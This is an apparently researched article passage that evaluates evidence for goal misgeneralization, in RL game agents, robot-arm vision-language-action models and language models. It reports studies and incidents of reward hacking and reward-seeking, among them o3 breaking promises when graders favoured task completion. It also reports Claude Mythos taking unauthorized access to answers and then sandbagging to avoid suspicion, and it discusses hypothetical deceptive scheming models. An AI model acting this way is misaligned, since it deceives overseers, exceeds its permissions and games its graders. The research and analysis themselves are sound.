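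The reply is a weaker defense of any particular experiment, because it does not show that the ambiguity in a small game resembles the ones that real designers overlook. The coin's position is easy to notice and easy to vary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that some demonstrations rely on obvious and crude differences between training and test. Its example is the maze with the cheese always in one corner, which it regards as no evidence about more realistic settings. This criticism is fair to the maze, where the researchers fixed the cheese in place themselves, but less fair to CoinRun, whose designers had put the coin at the end of every level before anyone used the game to study goals.

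### A recognizable goal within reach

A demonstration needs a correlation with several further properties if it is to do more than illustrate ambiguity. One is that a person shown the training levels would name the intended goal. Otherwise the designer could call either outcome a failure after seeing it.

The intended goal in the colour-and-shape maze is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent trained on yellow lines shows goal misgeneralization by choosing a yellow gem if the designer meant it to collect lines. If it had chosen the red line, they could as easily have said that it was meant to collect yellow things. The intended goal is clearer in CoinRun, since most people would probably say it is to get the coin, though some might say it is to finish the level. Researchers could check by showing the training levels to a few dozen people and asking what the goal is, which would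 cost much less than training the agents.

Passing this check would mean that the designer's interpretation of the task was the natural one for a human, and that the network learned a different one. It would not mean that the agent should have learned the intended goal, because people have prior experience with coins and cheese that a newly initialized network lacks.

The agent must also be able to perceive the intended goal and reach it in the test. Otherwise, the result may reflect poor perception or lack of skill. Keys and Chests and the monster gridworld meet this condition best, because their agents open some chests and eat some apples during the test. It is less clear whether CoinRun meets it, because experiments by Trinh and colleagues suggest that the network discards the coin's position. In the colour-and-shape maze, the line sometimes vanished from the image.

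The agent must also have been able to learn something other than the proxy. If a designer deleted the cheese from the images that the mouse receives, the mouse could learn only to go to the corner, and the result would be known in advance. A good control is to train the same kind of network on slightly different levels and see whether it learns the intended goal. CoinRun agents learned it when researchers moved some of the coins during training, and monster-gridworld agents learned it when training episodes lasted 100 steps. The agent that followed a misleading bot has no comparable control, because the researchers only proposed training with a wider range of partners.

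### Evidence against the proxy

The most direct way to answer the sceptic is to use a training set that contains evidence against the proxy. The monster gridworld's training set did, because agents earned points only for apples. A sceptic can still argue that this evidence was rare or weak.

The training-compatible goal set helps to show the difference. If two goals have no best action in common in some situation the agent visited, at most one of them can be in the set, because the agent's action there is best for at most one. CoinRun never creates such a situation, and both goals stay in the set. Keys and Chests can create one if the trained agent would detour for a spare key while a chest was within reach, since that action would not be the best one for opening chests quickly. The intended goal would then drop out of the set, even though the reward had always been for chests.

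The expert-following agent had a different kind of evidence, since it could observe penalties during the test. This makes its behaviour look more foolish than the coin-game agent's, but an agent can use penalties to change course only if it has learned to. Training gave this agent little incentive to learn that, because the expert it followed was nearly always right.

### Where the correlation came from

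An experiment can show what agents do with a correlation between the intended goal and a proxy even if a researcher planted it. If the correlation was already there, the experiment also shows that such correlations occur without anyone trying to create them. Of the six experiments compared below, only CoinRun and the expert-following agent show this.

The rulers were already in the photographs of skin lesions. By contrast, in another image classifier case that Shah and colleagues describe, researchers deliberately trained the classifier on wolves that were always in snow and found that it called any animal in snow a wolf.

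Correlations that nobody planted can still make poor demonstrations. For example, if a tumour classifier learns to detect rulers instead, calling "detect rulers" its goal is a stretch. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* argues that such a system fails to diagnose tumours, which looks like a capability failure, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so badly. The second point holds only if developers test the system on pictures that contain a ruler or a tumour but not both.

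### A coherent and costly failure

Success at the proxy is more convincing when the agent gives up reward to achieve it. If an agent repeatedly leaves its path to collect keys and loses reward by doing so, its behavior is hard to describe without mentioning keys. An agent that only picks up keys along its path may be indifferent to them. The loss also matters in practice, because pursuing a proxy does no harm if it takes nothing away from what the designer wants.

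The expert-following agent is the most striking case because it did worse than it would have by standing still. The monster-gridworld agents are the least striking because they still collected apples, though fewer than they could have.

Finally, the result should not depend on a single training run. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that changing the seed could reverse an agent's preference between colour and shape. If half the agents learn one goal and half learn the other, the experiment still shows that the training did not determine the goal, but it rules out general claims about which proxy agents prefer. A study of a single agent cannot show whether its preference would hold across seeds.

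The table applies these criteria to the six experiments. The answers about what people would say are guesses.

| Criterion | CoinRun | Fixed-corner maze | Colour against shape | Keys and chests | Monster gridworld | Expert-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People would name the intended goal | Probably | Probably | No | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| The agent can perceive and reach it in the test | Doubtful | Probably | Not always | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
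| Similar training can teach it | Yes | Yes | In some agents | Yes, in a later version | Yes | Not shown |
| Training contained evidence against the proxy | No | No | No | Weak | Yes, but rare | Almost none |
| The correlation came with the environment | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pursuing the proxy is coherent | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Pursuing the proxy is costly | Yes | Yes | Depends on what was meant | Yes | Somewhat | Very |
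| The result holds across seeds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | One agent studied |

CoinRun is famous partly because it meets most of these criteria, and its two weak points are the ones the sceptic raises. The monster gridworld is strong on both points, but it is less memorable because its failure is partial and the environment was designed to produce it.

### Clean results and surprising ones

No experiment in the table meets every criterion, and some of the criteria conflict. When the proxy and the intended goal correlate perfectly in training, the result is easy to interpret. Both goals call for the same behaviour until the test, so the test shows which way the agent generalized. But the failure is not very surprising, because the reward never favoured the intended goal over the proxy. A sceptic who already thought the agent was as likely to pursue the proxy as the intended goal has little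 reason to change any other belief.

An imperfect correlation makes the failure more surprising, because the agent learned the proxy even though pursuing it earned less reward than pursuing the intended goal. But the agent may only have needed more training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found for some agents in the dish maze, so the experiment should show that the agent's behaviour had stopped changing before the test. The agent may also end up with a mixture of goals, as in the monster gridworld, which is harder to describe and less persuasive on video.

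Training agents in the same environment with both perfect and imperfect correlations avoids much of this conflict. The CoinRun series started with a perfect correlation, then moved a growing share of the coins. The first agents give the clean result, and the later ones show how much contrary evidence it takes to change it.

Choosing between a planted correlation and a discovered one involves a similar tradeoff. A researcher who plants the correlation knows exactly what the reward was and which features varied. A correlation discovered in a working system is more realistic, but researchers may not have good enough records to tell whether the reward was correct, as with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting.

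### How readers received the first experiments

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the forum post that announced the first experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) hoped the experiments would convince machine-learning researchers outside the alignment community. Several readers were enthusiastic. Neel Nanda praised the videos and suggested cutting them into short clips like the widely shared one of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that had become the standard illustration of reward misspecification. Rohin Shah singled out CoinRun because it showed so clearly that the agent had kept its skills but not its objective.

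A video can persuade informed viewers that an agent has the wrong goal without showing them which wrong goal it has. Jacob Hilton, who had led the earlier study of a CoinRun agent's network, had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. That description became less certain after later tests, in which Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall and it kept going.

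Hilton also pointed out the difference between game versions that weakens the comparison with the older agent. The 2022 paper relied instead on measurements of the team's own agent.

Adam Shimi asked the most detailed questions, and the paper is relevant to several of them. Langosco and jbkjr had explained the agents' behavior in both CoinRun and the corner maze by a preference for simple actions. Shimi objected that finding the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The paper describes the CoinRun agent as pursuing a direction and the maze agent as pursuing a location, though it also lists CoinRun among the location proxies because of what the critic learned. Shimi also asked whether the pattern in the critic's estimates, which the post illustrated with one episode, appeared in others. The paper still plots only one typical episode, but it adds the comparison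 of 950 images and the 114 encounters with the permeable wall.

Shimi also observed that as the researchers moved more of the coins in training, goal misgeneralization became rarer but capability failures became more common. The reason is unclear, but Shimi guessed that these agents had learned that they should do something more complicated than run right, without becoming skilled enough to do it. An agent that dies early cannot reach the end of the level, so it cannot count as misgeneralizing its goal. Some of the drop in misgeneralization may therefore have come from agents that were worse at the game. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since Shimi noted that moving 2 per cent of the coins cut the failure to about a third.

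In the thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one reader thought Shah and colleagues' examples looked like capability failures. In the reader's view, one agent failed because its surroundings changed and it had no way to adapt, while the tree-chopping agent did rather well to learn from a single mistake. The reader also found it awkward to attribute goals at all to the language model in the third example.

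The objection about adaptation is weak for the monster gridworld. Those agents could see that the monsters were gone and could still collect apples, and agents trained on longer episodes did well even though their policies were also fixed during the test. The objection is stronger for the tree gridworld, where the agent may not have known that the forest would stop growing.

### From "it can happen" to "it is likely"

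A demonstration that met every criterion would still not show how common the failure is, especially if it was designed to display the failure, as many of Shah and colleagues' examples were. In the thread about those examples, another reader suggested that competent misgeneralization happens in odd circumstances rather than by default. One of the researchers agreed about the systems of the time but not about future ones, which would be more general and more competent.

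*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* called the evidence weak in 2023. Every example it found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, and it found no real-world harm. It quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of Shah and colleagues' paper, who said that the examples showed coherent but unintended behaviour, but that nobody could say for certain that the systems had learned goals. Deployed cases may be absent because the failure is rare, or because it is hard to identify without better tools for looking inside networks.

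Shah and colleagues propose a measurement that would help, which is to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they vary in the test. In a game, a researcher could list everything that the level generator never changes, such as the direction of travel, the background or the position of the coin. The researcher would then vary one feature at a time and compute

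fraction = (features whose change causes goal misgeneralization) / (features varied).

Features that don't cause goal misgeneralization are as important as those that do, but collections of striking examples leave them out.

The fraction would depend on how the features are counted. Someone who counted twenty shades of background as twenty features could make it almost as small as they liked. It could also miss failures that appear only when two features change together. Because results vary between seeds, each feature has a failure rate rather than a yes-or-no result.

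Nor is the fraction a probability of failure in use. Suppose that 2 features out of 100 cause the failure. If they change every day, the system will fail constantly, and if they change once a century, it may never fail at all. If only one feature changes at a time, a better estimate for a given period is

risk = sum over all features of P(the feature changes) × P(failure | it changes).

An experiment can estimate the second probability, but a small environment gives no information about the first, which depends on where people use the system.

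A published estimate of even the simple fraction is hard to find. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tested 298 maze agents with many different training histories, a large enough sample for such an estimate. But it varied mainly the colours and shapes of objects and had the agents choose between two of them, so its results show which objects agents prefer, not how often an ordinary change in the maze would lead them to pursue the wrong goal.

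## Would more capable agents, such as language models, fail in the same way?

More capable models have failed in similar ways in experiments, even when researchers told them the goal in words. In a study from November 2026, five of six models that control a robot arm kept reaching for where an object had been after researchers moved it. Language models have also learned proxies from training data that fit both the proxy and the intended rule. But researchers deliberately produced most of the language-model failures, so these cases give little evidence of how often a leading model learns the wrong goal in ordinary training.

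### What knowledge could change

Unlike the coin-game agent, a language model has already been trained to predict vast amounts of text (*pretraining*), so it can explain what coins and keys are for. Pretraining could change its inductive bias. A model trained on millions of sentences about prices would probably not infer from Alice's two flight bookings that she likes to pay more. Designers can also state the goal in words, and a model that detects an ambiguity can respond with a question about which goal they meant.

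But a model can know what its designers want without pursuing it. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical future systems. The *intended* model tries to do what its designers want. The *deceptive* model has some other goal but understands that its designers would penalize it for pursuing that goal openly, so it behaves well throughout training. Both models get the same score even when the reward is correct, so training could produce either one. The deceptive model's understanding of its designers does not prevent the failure and makes it harder to detect.

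Knowledge also makes new proxies possible. The coin-game agent could not have learned the goal of satisfying the program that scored it, because it had no information about that program. A language model may have learned a good deal about how developers score models, and the goal "produce whatever scores well" fits nearly any training task.

Greater skill can also make a wrong goal more harmful. Bengio and colleagues warn that advances in capability could allow AI systems to pursue misaligned goals more effectively and to deceive users, developers and oversight systems.

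These arguments are compatible. A model with more knowledge might learn the wrong goal less often but do more damage when it does.

### A robot told what to fetch

*Vision-language-action models* provide the closest recent counterpart to the moved coin. They take in camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm. Developers start with models pretrained on images and text, then train them to imitate demonstrations. They learn without a reward, but the demonstrations are correct because the arm always fetches the object named in the instruction. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, that object also stays in almost the same place every time, so "fetch the soup" and "go to where the soup usually is" require the same movement.

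Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two goals in six released models. In one test, they swapped the named object with another and left the instruction unchanged. In another, they left the scene alone and asked for a different object, which was not where it had been in its own training task. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

| Models | Named object moved | Same scene, different object requested |
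|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA | Almost always the object's old place | The place used in the scene's original task |
| π0, π0-FAST | Almost always the object's old place | The requested object's place in its own training task |
| π0.5 | Usually the old place, but the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes | Usually the requested object's place in its own training task |

The first three models largely ignored the change of instruction. The π models responded to it, but mostly by going to a remembered location. Telling the models the goal did not remove the ambiguity, because each instruction had always been paired with the same place in the demonstrations and so fitted both goals.

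An arm that returns to an old position might only be replaying a memorized movement. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) favours this explanation for the models it tested. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with nonsense such as "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models nearly always performed the original task even when the instruction named a new target. Such rigid behaviour resembles that of the mouse that has memorized one route through one maze, and it is hard to describe as the skilled pursuit of any goal.

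The case for goal misgeneralization is stronger for π0.5, because Zhang and colleagues found that it could locate the moved object. They measured *attention*, which controls how much each part of a network's input influences the processing of the other parts. When they moved a wine bottle, the attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent, but the arm usually still went to the old position.

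The researchers then blocked the two routes by which the instruction affects the arm. On the image route, the words influence how the network processes the picture, which then influences the movement. On the direct route, the words influence the movement without passing through the picture. Excluding any success that a remembered location could explain, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When every object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made little difference, and the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes.

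So the object's real position was already influencing the arm, but the remembered position usually outweighed it. The coin-game agent's network, by contrast, seems to have discarded the coin's position.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected many of the errors without further training, by strengthening the effect of the image route and removing that of the direct route while the model was running. On ten tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The model must already have had the skills for the additional successes, so the original failures in those cases were not due to a lack of capability. For one object, a bottle of barbecue sauce, the name drew little attention to the right place and the correction did not help. That looks more like a capability failure, although the arm's behaviour looked much the same as in the other failures.

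Comparing the models also gives evidence on whether pretraining protects against proxies. All three π models started from the same pretrained vision-language model, whose attention followed moved objects. π0 and π0-FAST lost this ability during general robot training, before any training on LIBERO demonstrations, while π0.5 kept it. Pretrained knowledge can thus disappear in later training, and even when it survives, it may not determine what the model does. π0.5 still tolerated moved objects better than the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its larger architecture and more varied training data, but no experiment has separated the effects of the two.

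### Two rules that agree in text

The design with red doors carries over easily to language. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to judge whether restaurant reviews were positive. In its 4,038 training examples, every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative review did. The researchers held back the counterexamples, such as a complaint about the ambiance, for testing. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever the text mentioned ambiance. The distinguishing share was zero, so no training example contradicted this rule. As with the classifier that detected rulers, though, it is a stretch to call labelling reviews a goal.

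Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three training methods on mathematics, instructions with constraints, and questions about documents. They set the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right answer at either 10 or 90 per cent. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level, and no training method was best in every case. As in the mazes, the effect of a given correlation depended on the task.

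Neither study can show exactly which rules a model had available before training selected one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training the rules into the model themselves. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and multiple-choice questions that each began with a label, A or B, unrelated to the question's content. They first trained the model on 1,500 transcripts of two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time.

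The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers. After this training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Averaged over five seeds, its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65 per cent. On B questions, its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to 0. The same questions appeared under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer the B questions. When the researchers trained it on B questions instead, it answered as Bob and refused the A questions.

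A simple piece of mathematics explains why training selects a character. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has probability wᵢ and average training reward rᵢ, and the mixture as a whole has average reward r̄. Give each policy an adjustable score, with wᵢ proportional to e raised to that score. If training increases r̄ as steeply as possible, each score changes at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

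Policies with below-average reward lose ground, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the best reward eventually disappears. They also prove something about ties, which matter more here because the intended goal and a proxy often earn the same reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out like this:

| Policy | Starting probability | Training reward | Rate of change of its score |
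|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Proxy goal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Incompetent behaviour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 |

Training suppresses the incompetent behaviour. It also increases the proxy's lead over the intended goal, even though the two earn the same reward, because the proxy started ahead. If the intended goal had started at 0.3 and the proxy at 0.2, the intended goal's lead would have grown instead. In this idealized picture, pretraining can therefore help or harm, because further training strengthens the model's initial leaning, whether towards the intended goal or a proxy.

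The experiment has a weakness that CoinRun does not. A designer would want a model that answers under both labels, but neither Alice nor Bob does this. Because the researchers left that policy out, it is not surprising that the trained model did not follow it. Refusing also takes no skill. In a harder variation, each character responded to the other's label with the letter after the correct one, which it could do reliably only by working out the correct answer. Training on one label still made the model worse on the other.

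Another variation tested what happens when developers keep retraining a model on recent tasks. Each question was labelled with a year, and three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly acted as the 2024 character. After training on questions from 2025, it acted as the 2025 character 81 per cent of the time, and after training on questions from 2026, it acted as the 2026 character 96 per cent of the time. Each round fixed the failure the developer could observe, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Again, no character in the mixture answered those questions, so the result shows that this pattern is possible, not that it is likely.

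The original experiment gave the same result in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on the label left out of training fell to zero in every run. A larger model can therefore still follow a proxy that researchers have given it. This design cannot test whether a larger model would learn such a proxy from ordinary data.

### Gridworlds in text

Testing language models in the same kind of environment as the earlier agents allows a direct comparison. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted DeepMind's nine safety gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them. The prompt described the grid and the available actions but not the goal.

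Most of the reported failures are cases of reward misspecification. In Boat Race, for example, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, although the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow and back. The environment was built to reward this, so the behaviour does not show that the model misgeneralized a correct reward.

The reward is correct in a task called Distributional Shift, where the agent must reach a goal without touching lava and the lava's position changes between training and testing. The best possible score is about 40, and all four models fell far short of it:

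| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −35 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −55 |

These scores don't show goal misgeneralization, even though they look like it, because the models had not trained on the original layout and so had no opportunity to learn a proxy from it. The recorded episodes suggest a capability failure instead. In one, GPT-5-mini steered around the lava and reached the goal. In another, it reasoned that it was lined up with the safe gap when it was still below a lava square, and moved up. It had correctly identified the lava and the goal but lost track of its own position.

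A high safety score can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly on a task that measures whether an agent avoids being switched off. But its written reasoning showed that it had misidentified the square that switches it off as an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

One comparison supports the argument that knowledge helps. On the hidden measure of lap completion in Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 without a stated goal and 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at greater length, scored 48 without being told the goal, apparently because it inferred from the layout that the grid was a track. However, completing laps also earned more ordinary reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking collected 24 points, against 9 for GPT-5-mini with its back-and-forth steps. The comparison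 therefore suggests that a capable model can work out the intended task, but not that it will put the designers' intention ahead of the reward.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four sizes of another model, Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In Distributional Shift, every size learned the task, and validation scores rose along with training scores. In Island Navigation, where the reward is also correct, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. They apparently treated it as the goal because both end the episode, and a short episode is penalized less than a long, unsuccessful search. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the real goal, so a larger model will sometimes learn the intended behaviour when smaller ones don't, although the result was unstable even at that size. None of this is goal misgeneralization, since the models that walked into the water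 also scored badly in training.

None of these experiments cleanly tested the effect of model size. A clean test would train small and large models on the same data, in which the intended goal and the proxy agree, and then count how many runs of each size follow the proxy when the two differ.

### When the grader is the proxy

The proxies so far have been features of a task, such as a place, a word or a label. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a proxy that only a model with some knowledge of its own training could learn, which is reward from the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A *reward-seeking* model does what it believes the grader rewards, whether or not its users or developers want it.

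This proxy is unusually hard to rule out. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, no training task can distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, however varied the tasks are. Training on the tasks with the highest regret would not help either, because a model that always gets the grader's highest score has no regret on any task the grader scores.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two goals by changing what the model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

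gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other party prefers it).

A model that responds only to the grader would have a gap near 100 percentage points, and one that ignores both parties would have a gap near zero. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference directly in the prompt because a capable model might recognize the test and respond to what it inferred the tester wanted. GPT-5.5 did this in one trial where the preference was stated.

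They applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its work without it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader preferred a finished task | Broke it when the grader preferred honesty | Gap |
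|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promises at a similarly high rate before it trained on any of the documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on believing that the grader would reward honesty. On trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during the run. The gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

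*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example from the run. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The team selected this transcript, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

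This is the best evidence that more training can make a proxy stronger in a capable model, but the late version had more reinforcement learning than the early one and was presumably also more capable, so the experiment doesn't show which of these increased the gap. The original reward may also have been incorrect. Højmark and colleagues note that models often exploit faulty graders when they train on coding tasks. If some of o3's graders rewarded work that its developers would have rejected, training reinforced satisfying the grader over doing what the developers wanted, and at least part of the problem was reward misspecification.

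Højmark and colleagues found further support for that explanation when they compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy that another group had trained to cheat for reward. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the copy. Training on a faulty reward can therefore strengthen a general tendency to follow graders, even in tasks that involve no cheating.

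### Reading a goal from a deployed model

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a misbehaving model already in use has misgeneralized its goal, because they do not know what its training rewarded. InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting was an early example of this difficulty, which limits the value of such cases as evidence, even though they would seem more convincing than any of these experiments.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) encountered the same difficulty with a simpler proxy. It studied models that rely on a question's grammatical pattern because that pattern accompanied a particular topic in training. GPT-4o and Llama 4 did worse when the usual pairing changed, but the paper called these two results speculative because the researchers could not confirm that either model had trained on the data containing the correlation.

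*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* points out that leading systems typically go through several training stages, including pretraining, training on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If language models keep preferences from earlier stages, as the paper's maze agents did, an outsider would need to know what each stage rewarded and the order of the stages.

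An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 shows how important this information is. According to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, language models that learned *reward hacking* in environments from Anthropic's production training became misaligned more broadly. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is awarded, for instance by making a test pass without solving the problem. Training rewarded the cheating, so the cheating itself was a case of reward misspecification. The broader misbehaviour is harder to classify. It appeared in situations unlike those where the models had learned to cheat, which suggests misgeneralization, but the models were generalizing from a reward that was already wrong.

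Anthropic could connect the misbehaviour to the cheating because it controlled the training. Someone who had only the finished model would see the misbehaviour but could not tell from it whether training had rewarded it directly, rewarded something related to it, or never included a similar situation. It would clearly be goal misgeneralization only in the last case, and only if the reward had been correct.

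Even complete records of the reward would not identify the model's motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why by treating a model as a collection of internal patterns that each influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward, regardless of what the patterns aim at. Several kinds of motive can therefore do equally well:

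| Motive | What the model wants | Why it earns reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward itself, or something close to it, such as continued influence over its own behaviour | Reward is the aim, or leads directly to it |
| Scheming | Some later outcome, such as long-term power | Earning reward helps it to reach deployment with its goal intact |
| A *kludge*, or patchwork | Many narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the user | Each one works in some part of training |

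Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos that fits all three kinds of model. Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A fitness-seeking model might do this to protect its reward, while a scheming model might do it to avoid attention that could deprive it of later opportunities. A patchwork model might have learned separate habits of looking for answers and of making its work look plausible. The stated reason rules out an innocent mistake, but it doesn't show what Claude Mythos was trying to protect.

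The distinction matters because the motives lead to different behaviour later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, argues that people often treat reward hacking as if the behaviour alone showed what caused it. A model that coherently pursues reward has an incentive to find new ways of getting it as its abilities grow, while a model that cheats out of a collection of narrow habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from those it used in training.

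Theory is only of limited help in guessing which motive a model has. The original post argues that a patchwork of motives does badly whenever training introduces a new kind of task, so training favours more general motives, but that a patchwork might be enough if developers use only a handful of reward functions. It also mentions that there are, in some sense, many more possible scheming goals than fitness-seeking ones. A commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without explaining which ones neural networks tend to learn.

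Developers can test for some of these motives with a method from the post, which is to make a credible offer of high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants reward should accept, even if developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants to keep its influence should decline to hide its motive. But a model with the intended goal would also decline, so the test could expose a simple reward-seeker but would not distinguish a trustworthy model from a scheming one.

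A deployed model may also acquire goals outside training. The follow-up lists reflection as the most important influence missing from the behavioral selection model, and predicts that future systems with better memory and communication will develop some of their motives during use, much as culture shapes many human motives. If so, knowing exactly what training rewarded would explain only part of what such a system was trying to do.
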